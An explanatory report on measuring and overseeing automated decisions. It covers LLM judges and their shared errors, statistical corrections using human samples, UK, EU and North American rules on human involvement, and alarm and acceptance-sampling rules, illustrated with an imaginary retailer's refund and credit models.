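Companies often test a judge by how often it agrees with people. At the retailer, a judge that never flags anything is useless, but it agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. A judge that catches all 200 errors and wrongly flags 200 correct decisions also agrees 98% of the time. The true error rate is 2%, but the first judge's estimate is 0% and the second's is 4%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this holds generally. With 98% agreement, a judge's estimate can be up to 2 points too high or too low, unless the true rate is too close to 0% or 100% to allow an error that large.

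Choi and colleagues tested how much human work model judges save when people use a small set of human labels to correct for the judges' mistakes. Eight models judged each other's answers to exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. Over 410,000 of the judgements were on the text questions of MMLU-Pro, and nearly 56,000 were on the picture questions of MMMU-Pro. For each pair, the researchers calculated how many human labels they would need to estimate the judged model's accuracy with the judge's help, and how many they would need to get the same precision by checking random answers without the judge.

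Using a second model as the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 model pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which needed about 30% fewer labels than direct checking. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of those answers correctly.

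GPT-5.5's own accuracy, about 80.5%, helps explain the difference. A judge that accepts all of its answers is right 80.5% of the time. A hypothetical judge that accepts 97% of the right answers would be right 84% of the time even if it also accepted 70% of the wrong ones. To correct for such a judge's errors, the formula divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates, here 27 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any uncertainty in the labels.

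In the six favourable pairs, a company would still have to pay for the judge. Choi and colleagues calculated that the judge saves money overall only if a human label costs more than $0.09 in the best case and more than $21.55 in the worst.

Their calculation favours judges in one respect, because it assumes that people can get all the right and wrong answers they need to test the judge without having to search for them. The retailer's staff would have to review about 5,000 randomly sampled decisions to find 100 wrong ones. But the calculation uses a less precise correction formula than the best available, so the result doesn't rule out savings from a better design.

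### Mistakes that models share

If the judge's errors were unrelated to the first model's, the judge would usually catch the first model's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined this with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They took the 12 most confident errors that one of them, Jev, made in each of seven collections of texts rated on a scale, 84 in total. Three LLM judges then rated the same texts.

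Of the 252 ratings, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer exactly. Independent errors would have produced an estimated 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. The judges repeated the wrong answer of the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, in 218 of 252 ratings (86.5%), against an expected 47.9%. With each supplier's more expensive model, 94.8% of the answers still repeated Jev's errors.

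These figures probably overstate the problem for refunds, because many of the ratings were matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters had disagreed among themselves, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a defensible answer. The models also didn't get the raters' original instructions. Health questions with yes-or-no criteria are closer to refunds. On those, the judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, which is less alarming but still far above the 24.8% expected if the errors were independent.

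Larger comparisons show similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When models judged other models' answers, they overrated less accurate models because they counted a wrong answer as right if they would have given it themselves.

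Having several judges vote helps less than it would if they made mistakes independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. At an 8% error rate, two independent judges would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases, while two judges with this overlap would both be wrong in about 5%.

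To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues use a formula for the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average error rate:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from smaller models, with ρ = 0.21, count as about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models, with ρ = 0.56, count as only 1.4. This effective number doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. Adding smaller models to a panel of leading ones doubled its effective number, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone (93.3%).

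For the retailer, shared errors matter most where the refund model is confidently wrong. If the judge also mistakes the promotion date on the faulty till's receipts for the purchase date, it will accept all 40 wrong refusals. If it still catches 80% of the other 160 errors, it will find 128 of the 200 errors, compared with 160 if it caught 80% of them all. It will also flag fewer decisions, so the refund model will appear to have improved.

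### Letting people correct the judge

A better design has the judge check everything and people check a random part, without seeing the judge's answers. The retailer then uses the human results to correct the judge's overall rate, just as the difference estimator corrects an error rate implied by confidence scores. When a model supplies the ratings, statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

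estimated error rate = judge's rate for all decisions − (judge's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 258 of the day's 10,000 refund decisions, or 2.58%. People review 500 random decisions and find nine errors (1.8%), while the judge flagged 12 of the same 500 (2.4%). The estimated error rate for the day is 2.58% − (2.4% − 1.8%) = 1.98%.

The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate. If the judge accepts every receipt from the faulty till, the human reviewers will find those errors in their sample in proportion to how common they are, and the correction will include them. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the sample is random and the reviewers are right.

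Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is more precise than the correction that divides by the gap between the judge's two rates, which is the kind that Choi and colleagues tested. For the retailer's judge, which catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions, the standard errors with 500 human reviews are:

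| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| People's sample alone | 0.63 points |
| Judge's rate, corrected by dividing by the gap | 0.64 points |
| Judge's rate, corrected by the difference in the sample | 0.52 points |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | 0.45 points |

The retailer would do slightly better to ignore the judge than to use the older correction. The last row starts from the human reviewers' 1.8% and adds only 0.62 times the difference between the judge's rate for all decisions and its rate for the sample, which gives 1.8 + 0.62 × (2.58 − 2.4), or about 1.9%. The weight, 0.62 here, should be smaller for a less informative judge and zero for a useless one. The retailer has to estimate it from its own reviews, and with only nine errors, the estimate will be rough.

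Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews this design needs. Let n* be the number needed without a judge, N the number of cases the judge rates, and R² the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. R² is 0 if the judge's ratings are no help in predicting people's and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The required number of human reviews, n, follows from:

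1/n* = 1/N + (1 − R²) × (1/n − 1/N)

In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.7 and a study needs 200 human reviews without the judge. If the judge rates 2,000 cases, 65 human reviews are enough. Further judge ratings help less and less, because the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − R²) human reviews, which is 60 in this case.

For the retailer's judge, R² is about 0.49, so about 260 human reviews combined with the judge would give as precise an estimate as 500 human reviews alone. If the judge shares the first model's mistake about the faulty till, R² falls to 0.35 and the number rises to about 330. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it checks, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels. The retailer's model is right 98% of the time, so few judges are likely to be accurate enough to exceed that limit.

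A company can reduce human reviews a little further by having people review more of the kinds of cases the judge rates badly. Kim considers two groups of 500 cases, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. With the judge, people need to review 33 cases in the first group and 61 in the second to match 200 human reviews done without it. The gain over reviewing the same share of both groups is usually small. The largest in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, for groups that differed even more.

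### The labels people still have to provide

The retailer needs human labels for decisions the judge accepts as well as those it flags. Three reviewers who check all 258 flags will learn that 98 are false alarms, but they won't see the 40 errors among the 9,742 accepted decisions. Only about one accepted decision in 240 is wrong, so a random sample of 200 would most likely contain one error or none. Reviewers have to keep sampling accepted decisions over several weeks to measure what the judge misses, and they might also first notice the faulty till this way.

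The labels also have to be recent, because a correction, like a confidence threshold, can become wrong when the products, the prompt or the model change. Pinterest takes its daily human checks from the same random sample that the model labels, so the measured error rates apply to current posts. Its experts' gold set isn't enough on its own, because a set assembled for testing may contain a much larger share of difficult cases than an ordinary day's posts.

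People also have to decide what counts as an error. Both the judge's prompt and the correction depend on that decision, so neither can reveal that people have misread the refund policy. Kim's calculation also treats human ratings as correct and doesn't account for unreliable raters. The retailer should therefore have experienced staff settle cases where its reviewers disagree before it uses the labels to correct a judge. Some of the human time that the judge saves could usefully go to that work.

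## What do laws and regulators require?

A law on automated decisions can require a person to examine a case before the decision takes effect, or to examine it when the affected person asks. It can also require the company to monitor how the system performs across all its cases, which is the duty that a random sample would help to meet. The main laws combine these duties in different ways, and none of them prescribes a random sample of decisions:

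| Law | Person before the decision | Person on request | Monitoring of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No, with exceptions for sensitive data | Yes | Not in these articles |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under two of the exceptions | Not in this article |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some biometric identification | No | Yes |
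| EU Digital Services Act | No | Yes, after a complaint | Published accuracy figures |
| California's privacy regulations | No | An opt-out or an appeal to a person | Periodic risk assessments |
| Arizona's health-insurance law | Yes, before certain refusals | No | No |
| Canada's federal directive | Yes, for high-impact decisions | Existing appeal routes | Yes |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both versions restrict only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A refused kettle refund will seldom count, but a refused credit application does. Suppose the imaginary retailer also lets customers pay in instalments, and its model decides 10,000 credit applications a day with the same error rates as for refunds.

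### The UK's new rules

Until February 2026, people in the UK had a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects. The old text, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with a general permission to make such decisions, subject to safeguards.

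Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. For all other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the company to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. The retailer may therefore refuse credit without anyone reading the application, and it need not involve a person afterwards unless the customer asks. The Robodebt letters showed that few people may ask.

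Article 22D lets a government minister define what counts as meaningful involvement, through regulations that Parliament has to approve. The minister can also add safeguards, so the government could require companies to check samples without another Act.

The same Act lets the police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens after the decision and covers every such case, not just a sample. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that wording, a decision might not count as entirely automated even if nobody used the opportunity.

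The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The ICO had listed the final version for "Winter 2026" and still described it as forthcoming in its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November. According to the introduction to the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO will withdraw the older guidance only when the new version is ready.

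A statutory code of practice will follow and carry more weight. The ICO has had a duty to write it since 12 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, courts will have to take the code into account, and it is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

### Does a sample review count as human involvement?

The draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), says that reviewing a sample does not count as meaningful involvement. If it did, the retailer could check 200 credit decisions a day and avoid the safeguards for all 10,000. For every decision about a person, the reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result. The chapter states that "ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient" because it leaves some decisions unchecked.

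The ICO's reason applies even to a properly drawn random sample, which a statistician might not call ad hoc, because 9,800 applicants still get a decision that no person has considered. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, interprets it the same way.

The involvement also has to come before the company applies the decision to the person, while the outcome can still change. A reviewer who reads an application a week after the refusal may correct an injustice, but the refusal was solely automated when the customer received it. The draft could change before it becomes final, but this part seems unlikely to, because the Act itself refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision", and an audit the following week is hard to describe as part of taking it.

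The retailer can exempt individual decisions from the rules by having people make them. If it escalates the 1,000 low-confidence applications and the reviewers really decide them, the safeguards are compulsory only for the other 9,000. They also wouldn't be compulsory for a random 200 that people decided before any letters went out. The retailer would probably still offer the safeguards to everybody, since running two procedures is more work than it saves.

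The ICO also excludes some automatic results because the system didn't make the decision. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has software reject the others. The retailer's old program that refused every return after 30 days looks similar. Robodebt is harder to classify. People had set its rule too, but dividing yearly income into fortnights is more like an analysis of personal information than checking the type of a card is. If regulators read this exclusion broadly, it would remove the safeguards from the kind of fixed rule that did so much damage in Australia and Michigan.

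The ICO has taken a similar view of after-the-event checks on advertising run by AI agents. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports that the regulator expects more than a review of campaign results, and that companies should know what an agent may do and at which stages a person can intervene. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on agents generally, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator wants approval thresholds in proportion to the risk.

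### Job applications that nobody reads

Companies can easily misjudge their own legal position. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO collected evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common the problem is.

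Some employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* warns that these tools may be making the decisions themselves. It also reports that the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people, and gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. A recruiter who read 100 applications a day would need 100 working days to read them all.

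Candidates in the same round can get very different treatment. In one case in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected for a low score and the only human involvement is a manager's click. In other companies, software may reject an application below a set score before a recruiter can review it, as the ICO explains in its page for applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

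That score threshold differs from the retailer's, where a low score means that the model is unsure and a person reviews the case. In recruitment, a low score means that the model rates the candidate poorly, and nobody reviews the case. Recruiters therefore never see the mistakes among the people they turned away, which is the selective labels problem again.

The ICO allows employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision or to provide the safeguards and let the software decide. If they involve people, the regulator expects them to treat all candidates at the same stage alike. An employer whose recruiters read only the applications that the model scored with low confidence might therefore fail to meet this expectation, even though the same arrangement makes good sense for refunds. The employer could avoid this problem by giving every candidate the safeguards and treating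 the extra reading as a quality measure.

According to the summary in SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), the regulator also expects employers to test the whole stream of decisions regularly for biased results, and good practice includes considering a monthly bias review. Only a few of the employers in the study reviewed their outcomes regularly. Software can carry out a bias review on its own, for example by comparing the share of men and women who pass. Such a review will not find a model that misreads one candidate in ten in every group, because that requires someone to read applications and work out the right answer.

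Confusion over what counts as human involvement also affects national statistics. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that the figure is low because many systems keep people involved. But the companies classified themselves, and the ICO's work on recruitment suggests that some of them do so incorrectly. The assessment also cites a survey which found that 84% of organisations using AI check its outputs, but that could mean reading every output or only a few each week.

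### The EU: when a score is already a decision

The EU has kept the old Article 22, and breaking it can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million because software had suspended drivers with low customer ratings or suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some of their accounts. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover. Uber has appealed. The law firm adds that the process might also have been illegal in the UK, because the more permissive British rules still require a way to get a human review.

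Companies have often tried to stay outside Article 22 by placing an employee at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the article would not have covered the agency, which did not make the final decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

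The ruling gives the retailer a reason to sample its human decisions too. Suppose its staff formally decide every credit application after seeing the model's answer. A colleague could draw 200 applications that the model wanted to refuse and count how many the staff approved. If they approved none, a court might well conclude that they were drawing strongly on the model. That count would not prove it, since the model might have been right all 200 times, so the colleague would also have to check whether the staff had accepted any wrong refusals.

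In a 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court also held that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of an automated decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* points out that the UK loosened its own article just as this right became clear in the EU. A company needs records of individual decisions to provide such an explanation, and reviewers need the same records to check a sample.

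In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. In November 2026, Mills & Reeve still described the article as a right with three exceptions.

### EU duties that concern the whole stream

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring sample reviews. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit applications, select job candidates or decide on public benefits. The duties for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties would cover the retailer's credit model but not its refund model.

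Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article mentions automation bias. The article doesn't require anyone to read each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. In that case, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless a law exempts the police or border authorities.

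Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system operates. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Neither article specifies how much to check or how to choose what to check. A supplier could rely on complaints and how often employees override the system, though both are biased. It may be unable to draw a random sample instead, because the cases often belong to its customers.

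The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is more specific about measurement. Article 15 requires platforms' transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to give accuracy indicators for each official EU language. Meta reports its "automation overturn rate" under this Act. The Act doesn't define the rate of error, so a platform can publish a figure like Meta's, which depends partly on who complains. Requiring platforms to base the figure on a random sample of a stated size would solve most of this problem, and platforms such as Meta and Pinterest already draw such samples for their own purposes.

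When a user complains about a moderation decision, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Staff have to supervise the decision rather than make it themselves, so software can probably prepare the answer. But the rule against solely automated decisions suggests that a platform couldn't let software settle complaints and have people check only a sample.

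### Contrasting rules in North America

California's privacy agency has written regulations that companies must follow from 1 January 2027 if they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To stay outside them, a company must have a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the British test.

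California requires a covered company to let people opt out of the automated decision, with some exceptions. The most important exception applies when people can appeal to a human reviewer who is able to overturn the result. For a decision that only software reads, California's rule, like the UK's, therefore depends mostly on the affected person acting first.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, in effect since 1 July 2026, takes the opposite approach for health insurance. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorisation as not medically necessary, a medical director must review the case individually, using independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including a model. Anterior's software, which can approve a request but not refuse it, fits this kind of rule well. Approvals can still go through without human review. Insurers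 have a financial reason to look for false approvals but less reason to look for wrongful refusals, so the law requires a person to review refusals.

A California law on the same subject combines two of the duties. Since 2025, only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and insurers must periodically review their AI tools' performance and outcomes. These reviews could reveal errors with a common cause that a professional reading refusals one by one may miss.

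Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, grades systems on four levels by their impact on people. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule at every level, even when nobody reads a low-impact system's decisions. The directive doesn't specify how many decisions a department should examine.

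Regulators can require sample review when they want to. American law, for example, requires laboratories to re-examine a tenth of negative cervical smears and states to check random samples of food-benefit cases.

### The argument over oversight duties

Privacy groups mostly object that the duties are too easy to avoid. EPIC (2026), an American organisation that commented on the ICO's draft, fears a "loophole of a human pressing a button" while the software makes the real decision. *Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025), written for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, recommends extending the old Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. A company would then gain nothing by adding a person who only clicks. It would also have to offer human intervention in cases that a person had already decided, which could be expensive where the first decision was careful.

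Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* objects to the duties themselves. Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. As a result, he argued, the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, and an official who misses an error may be blamed for it. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that a system is suitable and that its form of oversight works, and then submit both for public approval.

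The evidence on reviewers supports the first half of this argument. The second half is harder to prove, because it requires knowing which systems a government would have rejected without the promise of a human check. Michigan's record only partly fits the argument. The investigators improved on the computer's results, but many of their findings were still wrong, and their involvement may have made those findings look sound.

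*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the legal scholar Johann Laux, answers part of Green's objection by distinguishing people whose involvement is a necessary part of the decision from people who correct decisions afterwards. Laux proposes ways to make each group more reliable. For example, institutions can assign oversight to several people and rotate them, so that it doesn't depend on one official who may be tired. Most of these safeguards resemble the planted errors and double reviews described earlier. They reduce reviewers' mistakes, but legislators still have to find out by how much.

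Other critics think mandatory review costs more than the errors it prevents. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro argued in 2018 that the GDPR's right to human review would raise the cost of using AI and discourage companies from adopting it. The retailer's refunds support their concern about cost. Reading all 10,000 requests at 2 each costs 20,000 a day, while the 200 errors at 50 each cost 10,000. Even with perfect reviewers, universal review pays only if an average error costs more than 100.

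For credit, benefits or jobs, an error can easily cost that much. Most of the cost falls on the person who was refused, so a company that counts only its own losses will review too little. This is a good reason to have a law, but not to require review of every decision if the reviewers are unreliable. The hypothetical reviewers in the section on escalation correct 80% of the model's errors and overturn 2% of its right answers. They would leave 40 of the 200 errors and add 196 new ones, so the day would end with 236 errors instead of 200, at a cost of 20,000. Limiting the duty to refusals or to doubtful cases, where the model is wrong more often, makes such an increase in errors less likely.

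EPIC argues against automation itself on the grounds that software saves less than promised if a company has to check and correct it constantly. EPIC adds that the ICO underestimates the time people spend fighting wrong decisions, and that some mistakes can't be put right, for example when an employer has already given the job to someone else. The ICO expects its guidance to do more good than harm, mainly by reducing harm to individuals and the need for legal advice, but describes this as an early assessment and has asked for more evidence.

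EPIC also asked the regulator what margin of error would be acceptable in life-changing decisions. Neither the UK's articles nor the EU's Article 22 sets one. A legislator who set a limit would also have to require a way to measure the error rate. For decisions that nobody reads, that would mean checking a random sample of both approvals and refusals against reference answers.

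## What should a bad sample trigger, and when can the sample shrink?

A reviewer finds a wrong refusal in the retailer's random sample, which the model scored at 0.96. The customer returned a toaster in time, but the receipt came from the shop with the faulty till, and the model read the wrong date. Approving this return takes the reviewer two minutes but leaves about 1,200 wrong refusals from the past month unreviewed.

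### From one error to the rest

Searching the log by shop will find those 1,200 requests. But if the till's software is the cause, other shops using that software will have the same problem, and only a search by type of till will find them. To learn when the problem began, staff can read a few refusals from each earlier week until they find no misread dates.

The log therefore has to contain more than a reviewer needs to judge one case. It should record the shop, the product and the source of each document, so that people can group requests. Alongside the label, it should keep the date that the model read from the receipt. A program could then compare that date with the date of the card payment and find the same mistake at shops nobody suspected. Other useful entries are the policy in force that day, any later complaint or goodwill refund, and the cause that a reviewer chose from the fixed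 list.

The retailer knows who these customers are, so it should pay them without waiting for them to apply. Few might apply, judging by the response to the Robodebt letters. The retailer's letter should explain the mistake and offer to cover any resulting costs, such as postage for a second claim.

Raising the confidence threshold would catch few of these wrong refusals, because they have high scores. A rule that sends every receipt from this type of till to a person works the same day but adds 40 reviews a day for each affected shop. Telling the model in its prompt which date to use takes less work in the long run, but the new wording could cause mistakes on other receipts. Before switching to the new prompt, staff should test it on the 1,200 requests and on several hundred decisions that reviewers have confirmed as right.

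Meanwhile, the software keeps refusing refunds, so the retailer has to decide in advance who may stop it. Holding every automatic decision would send ten reviewers 10,000 requests a day, and few employees would dare to do that over one receipt. Holding the refusals from one shop delays 40 customers a day, and any reviewer should be able to do it without asking. A duty manager could be allowed to stop all automatic refusals or restore the previous model version. The restart should be approved by someone who has seen the repair tested and whose bonus doesn't depend on fast refunds.

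Finding a problem achieves little unless someone is responsible for acting on it. CBS News' *Maryland wrongly paid SNAP benefits to $2M lottery winner* (2026) describes a state audit of food benefits. A computer match had flagged a recipient with a $2 million lottery win in July 2023, but the person was still receiving benefits in February 2026 and had collected $9,000 since being flagged.

### How many errors should raise an alarm?

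Two reviewers can check a random 200 of the retailer's 9,000 high-confidence decisions each day. At the usual error rate of 1%, they find two errors on average, but chance alone will produce four or five on some days. The alarm limit should be high enough that chance rarely triggers it.

With a limit of seven, the binomial distribution gives a 0.43% chance of an alarm on an ordinary day, or one false alarm in about 233 days. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the daily chance rises to 10.9%, so the alarm takes 9.2 days on average. The model makes 90 extra wrong decisions on each of those days, or about 830 on average before the error is caught. There is a one-in-ten chance that the alarm takes more than 20 days.

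This rule evaluates each day separately, so five days in a row with six errors would never set it off, although together they would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence across days. One simple version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, in which the retailer keeps a running score. Each day it adds the number of errors, subtracts three, and resets the score to zero if the result is negative. It raises the alarm when the score reaches six. Daily counts of 5, 4, 3 and 6 give scores of 2, 3, 3 and 6, so the alarm goes off on the fourth day even though no day had seven errors. The retailer subtracts three because it is between the two errors expected on a normal day and the four expected after the error rate doubles, so the score tends to fall in normal times and rise after a doubling.

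| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six errors in a day | 62 days | 4.7 days | 420 |
| Seven errors in a day | 233 days | 9.2 days | 830 |
| Eight errors in a day | about 990 days | 20 days | 1,800 |
| Running score of six | about 430 days | 6.2 days | 560 |

The running score is better than the seven-error rule on both counts, using the same 200 reviews. Its advantage disappears when the change is large. If confident errors triple, as in the damaged-phones example, both rules take about two and a half days.

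Reviewers' mistakes can also cause an alarm. A new reviewer who wrongly faults one correct decision in 100 roughly doubles the number of errors found. After an alarm, someone should therefore re-read the faulted decisions, and some that the same reviewer accepted, before the retailer changes the model.

The limit has to be lowered when the model improves. Once the retailer has dealt with the till, the model's confident errors fall from 90 to 50 a day. If they later double to 100, the old seven-error rule will take more than four months on average to trigger.

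### What factories do

tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post for software engineers, recommends borrowing a method from manufacturing. Western Electric made too much telephone equipment in the 1920s to inspect every piece, so statisticians at Bell Labs developed acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the whole lot unless the sample contains more than a set number of defects. The number depends on the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst defect rate that the buyer will routinely tolerate.

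The retailer could treat each day's 9,000 high-confidence decisions as a lot. It might accept a day with up to five errors in a sample of 200, or, under a stricter plan, up to three:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance, up to five errors | Chance of acceptance, up to three errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 86% |
| 2% | 79% | 43% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 6% | 1% |

Each column gives points on an operating characteristic curve. The stricter plan catches more bad days but also rejects 14% of ordinary days. No plan with this sample size could enforce the AQL of 0.1% that tianpan.co gives as an example for refund decisions. Even if the retailer accepted only days with no errors in the sample, a model with ten times the tolerated error rate would pass on 13% of days.

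Factory standards also specify when to change plans. Under the usual rules of the American standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, an inspector moves from normal to tightened inspection when two of five consecutive lots fail. Tightened inspection generally keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects. The inspector returns to normal inspection after five accepted lots in a row, but if lots keep failing, the buyer stops accepting deliveries until the supplier has fixed the process. After ten accepted lots in a row under normal inspection, the inspector can move to reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample, if production is steady and the responsible person agrees. Reduced inspection ends if a single lot fails.

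These rules help the retailer mainly because it must write them down before it knows the results. A manager under pressure to save money then can't decide that three good days are enough to shrink the sample.

Rejecting a lot is harder for the retailer to copy. A factory can keep a bad lot in the warehouse and inspect every piece, but the retailer's refusal letters have usually already gone out, and re-reading 9,000 decisions would take 90 working days. The retailer can hold a lot only where it delays acting on the decisions, as with refunds that go to the bank at midnight.

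Reduced inspection also relies on tomorrow's production resembling today's. A machine that wears out gradually gives some warning, but a model update changes the whole system at once. Ten good days with the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so the retailer should treat an update like a new supplier and return at least to the normal plan.

A plan that counts only the total number of errors can react very slowly to clustered ones. If a second, equally busy shop installs the faulty till, confident errors rise from 90 to 130 a day. The seven-error rule would take about 37 days on average to raise an alarm, by which time nearly 1,500 more customers would have been wrongly refused. But the daily sample contains a receipt from the new till on most days, and the third one turns up after three or four days on average. A separate alarm for any specific cause that appears three times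 in a week would therefore be much faster.

### Food benefits and the price of a bad sample

The American government has long tied money to the results of sample reviews, as in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people with low incomes buy food. The federal government has paid for the benefits, while the states decide who gets them and how much. Recipients, employees and ordinary software cause most of the errors, so SNAP is evidence of how organisations behave when a sample affects their budgets, not of how language models fail.

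Every month, each state draws one random sample of households that received benefits and another of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. The federal rules in eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* require a state with 60,000 or more households to review at least 2,400 benefit cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to use the sample size to challenge the resulting error rate. The minimum is the same for a state with millions of households, as expected when precision depends on the number of reviews. A state may not replace a selected household with another, which stops reviewers from avoiding awkward cases.

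*What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state human-services agencies, says that reviewers interview people and verify information independently, often with far more time than the employee who made the decision had. Federal reviewers then re-examine some of the state's cases. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) combines both sets of results by regression, a statistical method that uses the smaller federal sample to correct the larger state one, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*.

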